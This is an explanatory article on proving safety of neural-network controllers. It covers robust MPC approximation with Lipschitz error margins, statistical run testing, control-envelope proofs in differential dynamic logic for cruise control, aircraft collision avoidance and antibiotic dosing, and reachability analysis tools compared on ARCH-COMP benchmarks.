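Suppose the MPC would choose the action u in state x, but the network outputs u + e. The tank then moves to f(x, u + e) instead of f(x, u), where f is the model that gives the next state. How far apart these two states can be depends on a Lipschitz constant, which is a bound on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If L_fu is the Lipschitz constant of f in the action, and the error is never larger than ε, then

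|f(x, u + e) − f(x, u)| ≤ L_fu × ε

For the reactor, L_fu is 0.05, because the inflow replaces about 5% of the tank's contents in half a minute. Alsmeier and colleagues allow an error of ε = 0.05 mol/L, a tenth of the action's range. The next state is therefore off by at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 mol/L. They add 0.001 mol/L for other disturbances, for a total of 0.0035 mol/L per step.

The problem no longer involves the network, only a tank with a disturbance of up to 0.0035 mol/L at every step. Control engineers had methods for handling bounded disturbances long before anyone used networks in this way.

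An ordinary MPC leaves no room for such pushes. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, trained a network to imitate an MPC for two connected water tanks, without any margin. They then examined the ten-step plans that the network produced for the states in its own training data. Only 38.56% of the plans satisfied every constraint. The likely reason is that the cheapest plan often runs right along a limit, where even a tiny error can cross it. (Wang and colleagues correct the plans online, which raises the share to 99.92%.)

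### Margins that grow along the plan

Robust MPC keeps its plans away from the limits, as the braking margin did for the car. The margin depends on how far ahead the planned state is, because early deviations can grow. In the reactor, two neighbouring states can move apart by a factor of up to L_fx = 1.11 per step. After n steps with a push of up to 0.0035 each, the tank can be this far from the plan:

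rₙ = 0.0035 × (1 + 1.11 + 1.11² + … + 1.11ⁿ⁻¹)

This gives 0.0035 after one step, 0.022 after five and 0.050 after nine. The concentrations planned for nine steps ahead must therefore lie between 0.10 and 0.40 mol/L. The planned inflow must lie between 1.05 and 1.45 mol/L, so that the network's error can't push the actual inflow outside its allowed range.

These margins are just large enough to guarantee that there is always a valid plan. Suppose there is one now. Half a minute later, the tank is up to 0.0035 away from its planned state. If the controller followed the rest of the old plan, this deviation could grow to 0.0035 × 1.11ⁿ after n more steps. But the state that was n + 1 steps ahead is now n steps ahead, so its required margin has shrunk from rₙ₊₁ to rₙ, a difference of exactly 0.0035 × 1.11ⁿ. This offsets the deviation, so the old plan is still valid. It is one step too short,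 but it ends in a small region around the target, and a simple known controller can supply the missing step from there or from slightly outside. The same argument applies to each later half minute.

The network never computes a plan. A valid plan only has to exist in every state the tank reaches, because the MPC's action is then defined there and the network's action is within ε of it.

However, the margins grow quickly with the length of the plan. The reactor's MPC plans ten steps ahead. If it planned 20, the margin at the 19th step would be 0.199 mol/L on each side, leaving almost nothing of a range 0.4 mol/L wide. Alsmeier and colleagues describe the same problem for their other example, a drone that moves only up and down and plans 30 steps ahead. By the 29th step, the margins take up 31% of the range of altitudes and 37% of the range of speeds. The drone may still fly in the outer parts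 of these ranges, but only where it has a plan that leads back towards the middle.

The margins grow like this because the calculation assumes that nothing corrects a deviation while the plan runs. Other versions of robust MPC account for a simple feedback controller that pulls the system back towards the plan. If this controller reliably shrinks deviations, the margins level off. Alsmeier and colleagues mention this option but don't pursue it themselves, because it requires a proof for each system that the deviations shrink.

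### How close the training points must be

The MPC is safe as long as the network's error is at most ε in every state. The training data covers only finitely many states, so Alsmeier and colleagues also need a way to bound the error in the states between them.

Take any state x and the nearest training point x*, at a distance d. The difference between the two controllers at x can't be larger than the sum of three differences: between the MPC's actions at x and at x*, between the MPC and the network at x*, and between the network's actions at x* and at x. This is the triangle inequality, according to which a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

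|MPC(x) − net(x)| ≤ |MPC(x) − MPC(x*)| + |MPC(x*) − net(x*)| + |net(x*) − net(x)|

The middle term is the error at a training point, which is at most some known ε_D. The other two are at most L_MPC × d and L_NN × d, where L_MPC and L_NN are the Lipschitz constants of the two controllers. The error at x is therefore at most

(L_MPC + L_NN) × d + ε_D

This stays within ε if every state has a training point no farther away than

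δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

For the reactor, ε is 0.05, ε_D is 0.01, L_MPC is 3.1531 and L_NN is 3.5, so δ = 0.04/6.6531 = 0.0060 mol/L. Over this distance from a training point, the MPC's action can change by up to 0.019 and the network's by up to 0.021. Adding the error of up to 0.01 at the training point gives the allowed 0.05.

Covering the region this densely took 6,417,883 training points, close to what a rough calculation gives. In four dimensions, a square grid with a spacing of 0.006 leaves no state farther than 0.006 from a grid point. This grid has about 67 points along each side of the allowed box, or 20 million in all. The MPC has a valid plan in about 31% of the box, which contains about 6.2 million of those points. At 20.73 milliseconds per point, running the MPC on all 6.4 million training points takes about 37 hours on one processor thread.

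A smaller error ε allows narrower margins but needs more training data. If Alsmeier and colleagues had halved ε to 0.025 and kept the other numbers, δ would have fallen to 0.00225 and the number of training points would have risen about fifty-fold, to 325 million. A longer plan needs a smaller ε, because the margins have to fit within the allowed range.

### The network in the reactor

The network is tiny compared with its training data, with three inner layers of 32 neurons and about 2,300 weights and biases. After training, its largest error at any of the 6.4 million points was 0.0014 mol/L, well below the 0.01 mol/L assumed in the calculation.

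Alsmeier and colleagues then simulated 100 runs of 160 steps each, some starting close to the edge of the safe region. The table shows the computing times over these 16,000 steps.

| | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Robust MPC | 20.73 ms | 85.79 ms |
| Network | 0.59 ms | 1.85 ms |

No concentration or inflow left its allowed range, and the largest error was 0.00086 mol/L, about a sixtieth of the limit. Most of the 16,000 steps add little evidence, because each run soon settles near the target and stays there. If each of the 100 runs is counted as one independent test, the results rule out a failure rate above about 3% per run, at 95% confidence, and any stronger claim has to rest on the coverage rule.

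The reactor doesn't need the network's speed. It gets a new command every 30 seconds, and the MPC never took more than a tenth of a second on a laptop. A network could still be useful if the plant's hardware is too simple to run an optimiser. The drone is a better example of the need for speed, because it gets a new command every 50 milliseconds. Its MPC took 42 milliseconds on average and 214 at worst, while its network never took more than 2.

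### What the certificate depends on

Alsmeier and colleagues call their approximation "certified", and the word is justified for the network's side of the calculation. They measured the error at every training point. They also have a proven limit on L_NN, because a network's output can't change faster than the product of the limits for its layers. Whenever a training step pushed this product above 3.5, they scaled all the weight matrices down to bring it back to 3.5.

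The value used for L_MPC, the maximum slope of the MPC, is only an estimate. Alsmeier and colleagues moved the state very slightly at 10,000 points, recorded how much the MPC's action changed, and took the largest slope they found. The true maximum may be higher, and they added no safety margin for the reactor. The network's good fit still provides a margin. Because its error at the training points is 0.0014 instead of 0.01, the coverage rule holds even if L_MPC is as high as 4.59, which is 45% above the estimate. Wang and colleagues note that linear MPC needs no such estimate, because an optimiser can compute both the worst error and the error's Lipschitz constant exactly.

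The proof applies to the states in which the MPC has a valid plan. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated this region by running the MPC on a grid with 21 points per variable, spaced 0.02 mol/L apart. This spacing is more than three times the distance δ, so the edge of the region is known much less precisely than the coverage rule requires. The Lipschitz constants of the reactor model are also numerical estimates.

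An MPC's control law consists of smooth pieces, and it switches pieces when a different set of constraints limits the best plan. The proof requires the nearby training point to be on the same piece as the state. Where two pieces meet in a bend, this requirement hardly matters, because the limit on the slope holds on both sides. But if the action jumps, as it does for a car that must pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the proof can't use a training point on the other side of the jump. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage doesn't guarantee a training point on the right piece, and that the designer has to choose the density by trial and error.

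In the reactor, a large jump is unlikely. If such a jump ran across the whole region, about five of the 10,000 slope measurements would have straddled it and shown an enormous slope. A small jump could have gone unnoticed.

In the formal theorem, safety holds "almost surely" because the law isn't smooth on the boundaries between pieces, and random disturbances have zero probability of putting the tank exactly on a boundary. This argument doesn't cover thin pieces that contain no training point.

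So the theorem is sound, but for this reactor some of its conditions are estimated and one is assumed. More computing could improve the estimates. The number of training points is harder to overcome, because it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each further variable with the same range would multiply the number of points by about 67. Six variables would need roughly 28 billion points, which would take about 19 years to compute on one processor thread. The work is easy to divide, so 1,000 threads could finish it in a week, but two more variables would make it take thousands of times longer.

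### Checking the error on sampled runs

The idea of designing an MPC to tolerate a network's error is older than the coverage rule. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, applied it to another stirred tank, with two state variables and the flow of coolant as the action. Their MPC tolerates an error of 0.0051, or about 0.26% of the range of the action. It relies on the kind of feedback that makes deviations shrink, because it plans 180 steps ahead. They calculate that an older method, whose margins use Lipschitz constants, would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve.

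To check the error, they let the network control the simulated tank from random starting states and also solved the MPC problem at every step. A run passed if the two actions never differed by more than 0.0051 before the tank reached the region around the target. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower limit on the share of all starting states that would pass:

true share ≥ observed share − √( ln(2/β) / (2p) )

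Here p is the number of runs and 1 − β is the confidence. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. With β = 0.01 the square root is 0.87%, so at least 99% of starting states lead to a safe run, with 99% confidence. In the roughly 45 runs that failed, the error was too large for the proof to apply, but the tank may still have stayed within its limits.

The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The tank needs a new action every 100 milliseconds. The MPC took 710 milliseconds to compute each action and the network took 3, so the imitation was necessary in this case.

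This method needs neither L_MPC nor a training point on the right piece of the control law. If the network is wrong near a jump, some of the runs will probably pass through that area and fail. However, the guarantee covers only a proportion of the starting states, as in the tests of learned safe regions.

Testing complete runs is important because a network that is accurate enough in 99% of individual states may still be likely to reach one where it isn't during a run of several hundred steps. Wang and colleagues point out that their sampled bound holds for most states, while the stability theorem needs it to hold for all of them.

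### A smaller error needs a larger network

*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein inequality. Hoeffding's inequality deducts the same amount whether 50% or 99.9% of the runs pass. The empirical Bernstein inequality deducts less when almost all of them pass, because the result is then much less uncertain. For the 34,980 runs of Hertneck and colleagues, it would guarantee 99.8% instead of 99%.

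Yu and colleagues also chose a far smaller error limit because they wanted to prove that the system settles exactly at its target, not just near it. This requires the plan's cost to fall at every step despite the network's error.

| | State variables | Tolerated error, as a share of the action's range | Training samples | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues, reactor | 2 | 0.26% | 1.6 million | about 2,800 |
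| Alsmeier and colleagues, drone | 2 | 5% | 1.2 million | about 600 |
| Alsmeier and colleagues, reactor | 4 | 10% | 6.4 million | about 2,300 |
| Yu and colleagues, benchmark system | 2 | 0.0065% | 6 million | over a million |

With such a small error, the margins have little effect on which starting states have a valid plan. Only 95 points on a fine grid lost theirs. But the network has more than a million weights, for a system with two state variables and an MPC that plans only five steps ahead. Yu and colleagues consider this practical on small devices with a graphics chip, but the network is probably too large for the cheap processors on which engineers often want to use one.

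### Testing the constraints directly

Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, work with explicit MPC, the stored control law for linear systems, and use neither margins nor an error limit. Such a law consists of flat pieces, like the output of a ReLU network, and they prove that a network of a suitable size can reproduce it exactly. Training normally finds only an approximation, but it can be very compact. For two weights connected by springs, the stored law has 2,317 regions and takes up 692 kB. The network takes up 1.9 kB, runs in 1.6 milliseconds on a microcontroller with 32 kB of memory, and needs 1.5% longer on average to bring the weights to rest.

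To find out where the network is safe, they simulated 20,000 runs and recorded which starting states led to a violated constraint. They then fitted an ellipsoid that contains none of these states and tested it on 40,000 new runs. No run that started inside the ellipsoid violated a constraint. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be more than 99.9% confident that at least 98.5% of the starting states in the ellipsoid are safe. For a pendulum balanced on a cart, the figure is 97.0%.

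This test is simpler than the one Hertneck and colleagues use, because it doesn't require solving the MPC problem during the runs. It also works if the MPC's model is wrong, provided the simulator is accurate. But the ellipsoids are small. For the weights, they contain only 70.5% of the starting states from which the exact MPC is safe, and for the pendulum, only 53.3%. A more flexible shape covers 98.3% and 83.1%, but between 1% and 2% of the test runs that started inside it violated a constraint. Karg and Lucia recommend a fallback controller for safety-critical uses.

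### A robot arm with eleven inputs

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, tried the method of Hertneck and colleagues on a real robot arm. The network's inputs are the angles and speeds of four joints and the three coordinates of the hand's target. With eleven inputs, the coverage rule would require about 4 × 10¹⁹ training points at the reactor's density, far too many to be practical.

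On a real machine, the margins also have to cover the difference between the model and the arm. Nubert and colleagues measured this difference on test movements, found it was at most 0.06, and designed for 0.1. The network's error can take up whatever the model error leaves of the total allowance. They also changed how they measure the network's error. They compare where the arm would be one step after each of the two actions, rather than the actions themselves, so an error that hardly moves the arm counts for little.

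They trained a network with about 5 million weights on 50 million examples. To make the task easier, they left out the obstacles and kept only the constraint that the arm must not hit itself. The network computes an action in 1 millisecond, 200 times as fast as the MPC, and the arm reacts to a new target within 40 milliseconds instead of 400 to 800.

However, the statistical check failed because the network's error was small enough at only about 90% of the sampled points. If errors at different steps were independent, a run of 20 steps would stay within the limit only 12% of the time. Nubert and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for complete movements. They saw no failures in the experiments they report, but the commanded accelerations sometimes exceeded their limits. They attribute this mainly to measurement noise, which the arm's fast feedback controller amplified and which the margins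 did not include.

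## Adaptive cruise control: proving which network outputs are enough for safety

Robust MPC requires a network to stay close to one particular controller. This is stricter than safety requires, because most states have several safe actions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) therefore presents VerSAILLE, a method that checks only whether the network always selects a safe action. Like the ten ACAS Xu properties, this property concerns a single decision, but proving it also proves closed-loop safety for unlimited time.

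The main example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car from hitting the one in front. The front car drives at a constant speed. The state consists of the gap d between the cars and the speed v at which the gap shrinks. The action is the braking a, which is negative when the car accelerates.

### The cruise-control envelope

A control envelope is a set of permitted actions for each state, chosen so that any controller that stays within it is safe. The one for cruise control uses the same safe region as a car approaching a stationary obstacle:

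d > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bd

Here B is the strongest possible braking. The controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. In this region, the envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other action a if full braking would still be enough T seconds later:

(v − aT)² < 2B(d − vT + aT²/2)

The left side contains the closing speed after T seconds, and the right side contains the gap at that time. The gap must also stay positive throughout those T seconds. This requires a separate condition, v² < 2ad, when the car brakes so hard that the gap reaches its minimum before time T.

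Suppose the gap is 50 m, the maximum braking is 5 m/s² and T is 0.1 s. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car may do anything, even accelerate at 5 m/s². At 22 m/s it has to brake at more than 1.35 m/s², and at the limit of 22.4 m/s only full braking is permitted.

### From one decision to unlimited time

The safety proof is an induction over the controller's decisions:

1. The car starts in the safe region.
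2. In every state of the safe region, the network's action is permitted.
3. Every permitted action keeps the gap positive until the next decision, and the car is then still in the safe region.
4. Steps 2 and 3 therefore apply again at the next decision, and at every later one.

While the car brakes fully, v² and 2Bd fall at the same rate, so full braking never takes the car out of the region. The network therefore always has a permitted action.

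Only step 2 depends on the network. Step 3 is about the envelope and the physics, so one proof is enough for all networks. Teuber and colleagues prove it in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, using a proof program called KeYmaera X. In simplified form, the statement is

start in the safe region → [(take a permitted action; move for at most T seconds)*] d > 0

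The star means that the part in round brackets repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean that d > 0 holds after every possible run. The proof therefore covers trips of any length. It also covers every moment between decisions, because the logic describes the motion with differential equations instead of time steps.

A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into an ordinary formula about the state and the chosen action. The remaining task is to prove this for the network:

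the state is in the safe region → the network's action is permitted

Teuber and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee holds for any network with this property. After retraining a network, an engineer only has to check this property again.

### Splitting a nonlinear query into linear ones

Most solvers for neural networks accept only linear conditions, but the cruise-control property contains squares such as v². It also combines its conditions with "and" and "or" in ways that these solvers don't support. Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, to translate such properties into linear queries.

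The first step is to bound each curve above and below with straight lines. For a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², the edge of the safe region is the curve d = v²/10. For closing speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, this curve lies between the lines d = 3v − 20 and d = 3v − 22.5. States on or above the upper line are in the region, and states below the lower line are outside it. Only states in the 2.5 m wide strip between the lines remain uncertain.

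Mosaic then cuts the input space along such lines into pieces that don't overlap and collects all the unsafe outputs for each piece, so the solver analyses the network only once per piece. Cruise control needs 20 linear queries, instead of the 86 it would need if each set of unsafe outputs had its own query. If the solver finds no counterexample in any piece, the property holds, because the linear conditions include every unsafe case.

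A counterexample from an uncertain strip may be false. To check, Mosaic uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost any input. It inserts the linear formula for that region into the original nonlinear condition, and a second solver decides whether a real counterexample exists there. This is much easier than analysing the whole network, because the only unknowns are d and v. The check makes Mosaic complete as well as sound, meaning that it can always reach a decision, given enough time. By contrast, none of six general-purpose solvers could decide the original nonlinear query for the larger of the two cruise-control networks.

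### Two networks and a retraining

The smaller network has two layers of 64 neurons, and the larger has four. Teuber and colleagues trained both by reinforcement learning, not by imitation, but the proof works however a network was trained. They allowed gaps of up to 100, relative speeds of up to 200 and accelerations of up to 100, with a decision at least every 0.1 seconds. In metres and seconds, an acceleration of 100 would be about ten times gravity, so the example is a test of the method rather than a realistic model of a car. Each check took between 47 and 300 seconds.

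The larger network failed because it selected an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs, and simulations confirmed that such actions cause crashes. In one simulation, the network selected an unsafe action at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, when full braking would have needed a gap of only 3.1 to prevent the crash.

Because Mosaic finds all the regions that contain counterexamples, Teuber and colleagues could use them for retraining. They retrained the network twice, each time starting about 13% of the training runs in these regions. The resulting network is provably safe except when the gap is below 0.08 and the cars are closing at up to 2 or separating at up to 0.1. A backup controller can handle this small region by braking fully, because full braking is always permitted.

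Checking the retrained network took 124 seconds. Of four tools that compute reachable states over a limited time horizon, only one gave a conclusive result on the larger network. It took 711 seconds to prove that 0.009% of the states stay safe for 0.1 seconds.

### Vertical CAS with an existing envelope

Teuber and colleagues also checked the Vertical CAS networks. They used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe for aircraft collision avoidance. The check covers intruders in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, and leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict".

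| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
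| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the network advises a climb and then a descent, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a partial search found collisions even for the two previous advisories that are safe in level flight.

Julian and Kochenderfer had proved their Vertical CAS networks safe for pilots who respond at once. Both results can be correct because their proof follows the aircraft from its permitted starting states, whereas VerSAILLE checks every state in the envelope's safe region, including some that the aircraft may never reach with that network and previous advisory.

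### When a network outside the envelope is still safe

The single-decision property is sufficient for safety, but not always necessary. A safe network can violate it in states that never occur, or because the envelope forbids some safe actions. Neither case matters much for cruise control. The car may start anywhere in the safe region, so every counterexample is a possible starting state. If the network's action in that state lasts the full T seconds, even full braking afterwards cannot guarantee safety.

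An envelope is stricter when it has to allow for other drivers. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) extended the method to a motorway lane where the car in front can brake at any time. The envelope assumes that this car may brake as hard as possible. The paper's first network had 14,917 regions with counterexamples. Emergency stops were rare in its training, and it crashed in 99.6% of test runs in which the car in front made one. A monitor that replaced actions outside the envelope reduced the crash rate to zero.

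They then trained a second network on many more emergency stops, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. The check still found 11,059 regions with counterexamples, and simulations from these regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car in front braked hard. At least 2,346 of the regions led to no crash in these simulations, but the crashes from the others show that the 1,000 test runs had missed many unsafe situations.

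A similar problem occurred with an airship that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer trained to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but the check found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Crashes required particular sequences of gusts, which random turbulence almost never produced.

### Who builds the envelope, and is the model right?

VerSAILLE can't check anything without an envelope, and designing one by hand takes expertise. Two newer methods automate part of this work. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) treats control as a game against the environment. For each decision, the method calculates a set of states from which the controller can still win, and permits every action that leads to one of them. The paper proves that a most permissive envelope always exists, although its practical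 algorithm may find a less permissive one. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) starts instead from envelopes based on numerically computed reachable sets, and proves them safe in differential dynamic logic.

A correct envelope is of little use if it describes a different system from the one being controlled. The motorway simulator that Prebet and colleagues used came with networks whose "brake" command only lowered a target speed. At 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "braking" reduced the target to 15 m/s, so the car still sped up. The proof didn't apply to these networks, so Prebet and colleagues trained new ones that control the acceleration directly. Even then, some simulated cars crashed during full braking, which the proof rules out. The simulator's time steps were too coarse, and the crashes disappeared with finer ones. Here the error was in the simulator, but the model can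 also be wrong, as in the earlier example of the wet road.

The original cruise-control envelope also doesn't tolerate small errors in the network's output, because it permits only full braking at the edge of the safe region. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) show that this envelope isn't robust and modify it so that they can prove safety despite bounded errors in sensing, computation and braking. They then generate code that runs the network with rounding errors within the proven bound.

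Some envelopes can't be fixed by making the controller act earlier. Suppose a robot can only stand still or move towards a wall, and small errors can add to its speed. The errors can eventually push it into the wall however early it tries to stop, so the designer has to let it reverse.

### Antibiotic doses

The same kind of induction also works outside transport. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, apply it to a network that selects doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. Their single-decision property is

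present concentration + k × dose ≤ safe limit

where k is the peak concentration that one unit of the drug causes in that patient. If the limit is 20 and the present concentration is 12, the next dose may add at most 8 at its peak. Because the network's dose appears only as a multiple of k, the property is linear and an existing solver can check it directly.

Sirman and colleagues use the proof assistant Rocq to show that this property prevents an overdose after any number of doses. The doses must be far enough apart for each one to peak before the next is given. By then the concentration from earlier doses is falling, so it can't push the total over the limit later. The proof adds up only the doses the network has given, so it would need a small extension to cover patients who already have the drug in their blood.

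The proof also relies on a simplified model of the body and on the solver's unchecked answer. More importantly, the property only rules out overdoses. A network that never gave vancomycin would satisfy it but leave the infection untreated.

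## Computing every state a network-controlled system can reach

A control envelope covers unlimited time, but someone has to design it for each system. Reachability analysis works without one. It starts with a set of possible starting states and calculates, for each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers.

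Researchers compare their tools on a shared collection of benchmarks involving pendulums, vehicles and aircraft. Each benchmark consists of a model of the system, a trained network, a set of starting states and a requirement. In the pendulum benchmark, for example, the pendulum can start at any angle between 1 and 1.175 radians. The network must bring the angle to between 0 and 1 radian within half a second, then keep it there for another half second.

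### One step at a time

The calculation is a loop:

1. Enclose the current states in a simple shape, such as a range for each variable.
2. Bound the actions that the network can output for those states, for example with the interval or line bounds used on the ACAS Xu networks.
3. Put the states and actions through the model, and enclose all the states that can result.
4. Check the new set for unsafe states, and repeat from there.

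A robot driving towards a wall is enough to show what can go wrong. Let x be its distance from the wall in metres. The network has a single neuron, and its output u is how far the robot moves in the next step:

u = 0.5 × max(0, x)

next x = x − u

The robot halves its distance to the wall at every step, so it never reaches the wall. It starts between 1 and 2 m away. For these distances u lies between 0.5 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the next distance between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 m.

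| Step | True distances | Distances from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.5 |

Interval arithmetic treats the state and the action as independent, although the state determines the action. It gets the lower limit of 0 by combining a robot that is 1 m away with a movement of 1 m, which the network outputs only when the robot is 2 m away. The true range halves at every step, while the calculated range at first grows by half.

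The verdict for this robot would be "unknown". The calculated sets contain every state the robot can reach, but they also contain states it can't reach, so an overlap with the unsafe states doesn't prove that the robot can reach one of them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that "unknown" doesn't indicate whether a system is safe, since it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones whose calculated sets are too loose. Many tools therefore also run simulations to search for a real violation, which would prove the system unsafe. If they find none, the verdict remains "unknown".

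Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces makes the enclosures tighter. With ten pieces, interval arithmetic proves the robot safe for two steps but fails at the third. Each further step needs pieces a third as wide, so ten steps would take about 30,000 pieces even for a single variable.

### Keeping the state and the action connected

Recording how the action depends on the state works much better. The robot's starting distance can be written as 1.5 + 0.5α, where α is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The movement is then 0.75 + 0.25α, with the same α. Subtracting the movement from the starting distance gives 0.75 + 0.25α, which is exactly the true range of 0.5 to 1 m.

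A set written in this way is called a zonotope. In general it has a centre and several vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Several variables can share a factor, which preserves the connection between them. Other representations extend this idea:

- A star set also restricts the factors by linear inequalities. It can describe a ReLU network's output exactly, by using a separate set for each combination of active and inactive neurons.
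- A polynomial zonotope also allows products of factors, so it can represent curved sets.
- A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the error.

Zonotopes also help when a set rotates. Take a square of possible positions that turns by 45 degrees at every step. If the tool encloses it in an upright box each time, the sides grow by a factor of 1.41 per step. After one full turn the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is back where it started. A zonotope can rotate with the set, so it doesn't grow.

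Every representation leaves some error. Linear bounds on a neuron that may be active or inactive leave a gap, and nonlinear terms in the model need their own error interval. Each error adds new factors, so tools must occasionally merge factors to keep the sets manageable, which loosens the sets further.

The choice of polynomial can also matter. Most tools use a Taylor expansion, which is very accurate near one point but may be useless over a wide set. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1. With a polynomial of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, and a higher degree makes it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial, which is fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. The same problem affects controllers that blend two modes with a steep S-shaped function, and is worst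 where the controller switches between them. Xie and Alanwar report that some requirements change from "unknown" to "proven" when only the polynomial changes. For purely polynomial models, the two methods give identical results.

### Several steps at once, and from both ends

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN can preserve the connection within a step because it can analyze functions other than neural networks. Li and colleagues' tutorial combines the network and the model into one function that maps the current state to the next. The verifier bounds this function with straight lines and returns a box that contains every possible next state. Repeating this gives the sets for later steps.

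If the box is too loose, the verifier splits it along the variable that changes the output bound most, which isn't always the widest one. Suppose the lower bound on some output is −2x₁ + 0.1x₂, and the box is 1 wide in x₁ and 5 wide in x₂. Across the box, x₁ changes the bound by 2 and x₂ by only 0.5, so the verifier splits along x₁.

Restarting from a box at every step still discards the relationships between variables. A tool can avoid this by treating several steps as one function and bounding the final state in terms of the starting state. This gives tighter enclosures, but the function contains a copy of the network for every step, so analysing it soon takes a lot of computation. Most tools therefore combine the two approaches.

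Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, shorten the forward calculation by working from both ends. For a 50-step run, FABRIC calculates the first 47 steps forwards from the starting states, and works three steps backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that might lead to one. If the forward set after 47 steps contains none of these states, and no earlier forward set contains an unsafe state, the whole run is safe.

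Going backwards through a network is hard because many different states can produce the same action. Bak and Tran avoided this by rounding the states and running the network on each one. FABRIC instead uses an optimiser to find the lowest and highest value of each variable from which the system could reach the target set. These first bounds are very loose because the optimiser has to search every state in which the system may operate. FABRIC then repeats the search within those bounds. For a six-variable model of a rotating aircraft, repeating the search made the backward set about 200 times smaller.

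FABRIC can also prove that the system reaches a goal. For this proof, the backward set must contain only states that are certain to reach the goal, so an enclosure that includes any other states would be wrong. The table shows the times in seconds for the largest networks tested, all of which imitate an MPC.

| System | Variables | Steps | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
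|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| Simple car (Unicycle) | 4 | 50 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

A single forward calculation proves both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of the last two columns. By that measure, FABRIC is almost four times as fast for the car but takes twice as long for the aircraft. When only safety needs to be proved, it is faster for both. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand for each system and leave automating that choice to future work.

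### Results on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of verification tools, with a category for systems controlled by neural networks. The 2025 edition has 12 problems in this category, and in each one a tool must check whether a system avoids unsafe states, reaches a goal, or does both. In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett ran six tools on these problems, including their own new tool, CLIPPER. They ran these tests separately from the official competition and replaced each continuous-time model with a discrete-time one.

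CLIPPER treats the whole run as one large function and splits it where the expected improvement is greatest. It can split a neuron into its active and inactive cases, or split the range of a state variable at any time during the run. Four of the 12 requirements were false, including the one for the pendulum. The next table gives the times in seconds for CLIPPER and the two next-best tools on the other eight.

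| Benchmark | Variables | Steps | Neurons | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| TORA | 4 | 20 | 300 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 500 | 79.1 | 13.3 | unknown |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 30 | 192 | 3.5 | unknown | 20.0 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 128 | 865.1 | 265.1 | unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 128 | 105.5 | 7.4 | unknown |
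| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 512 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 192 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

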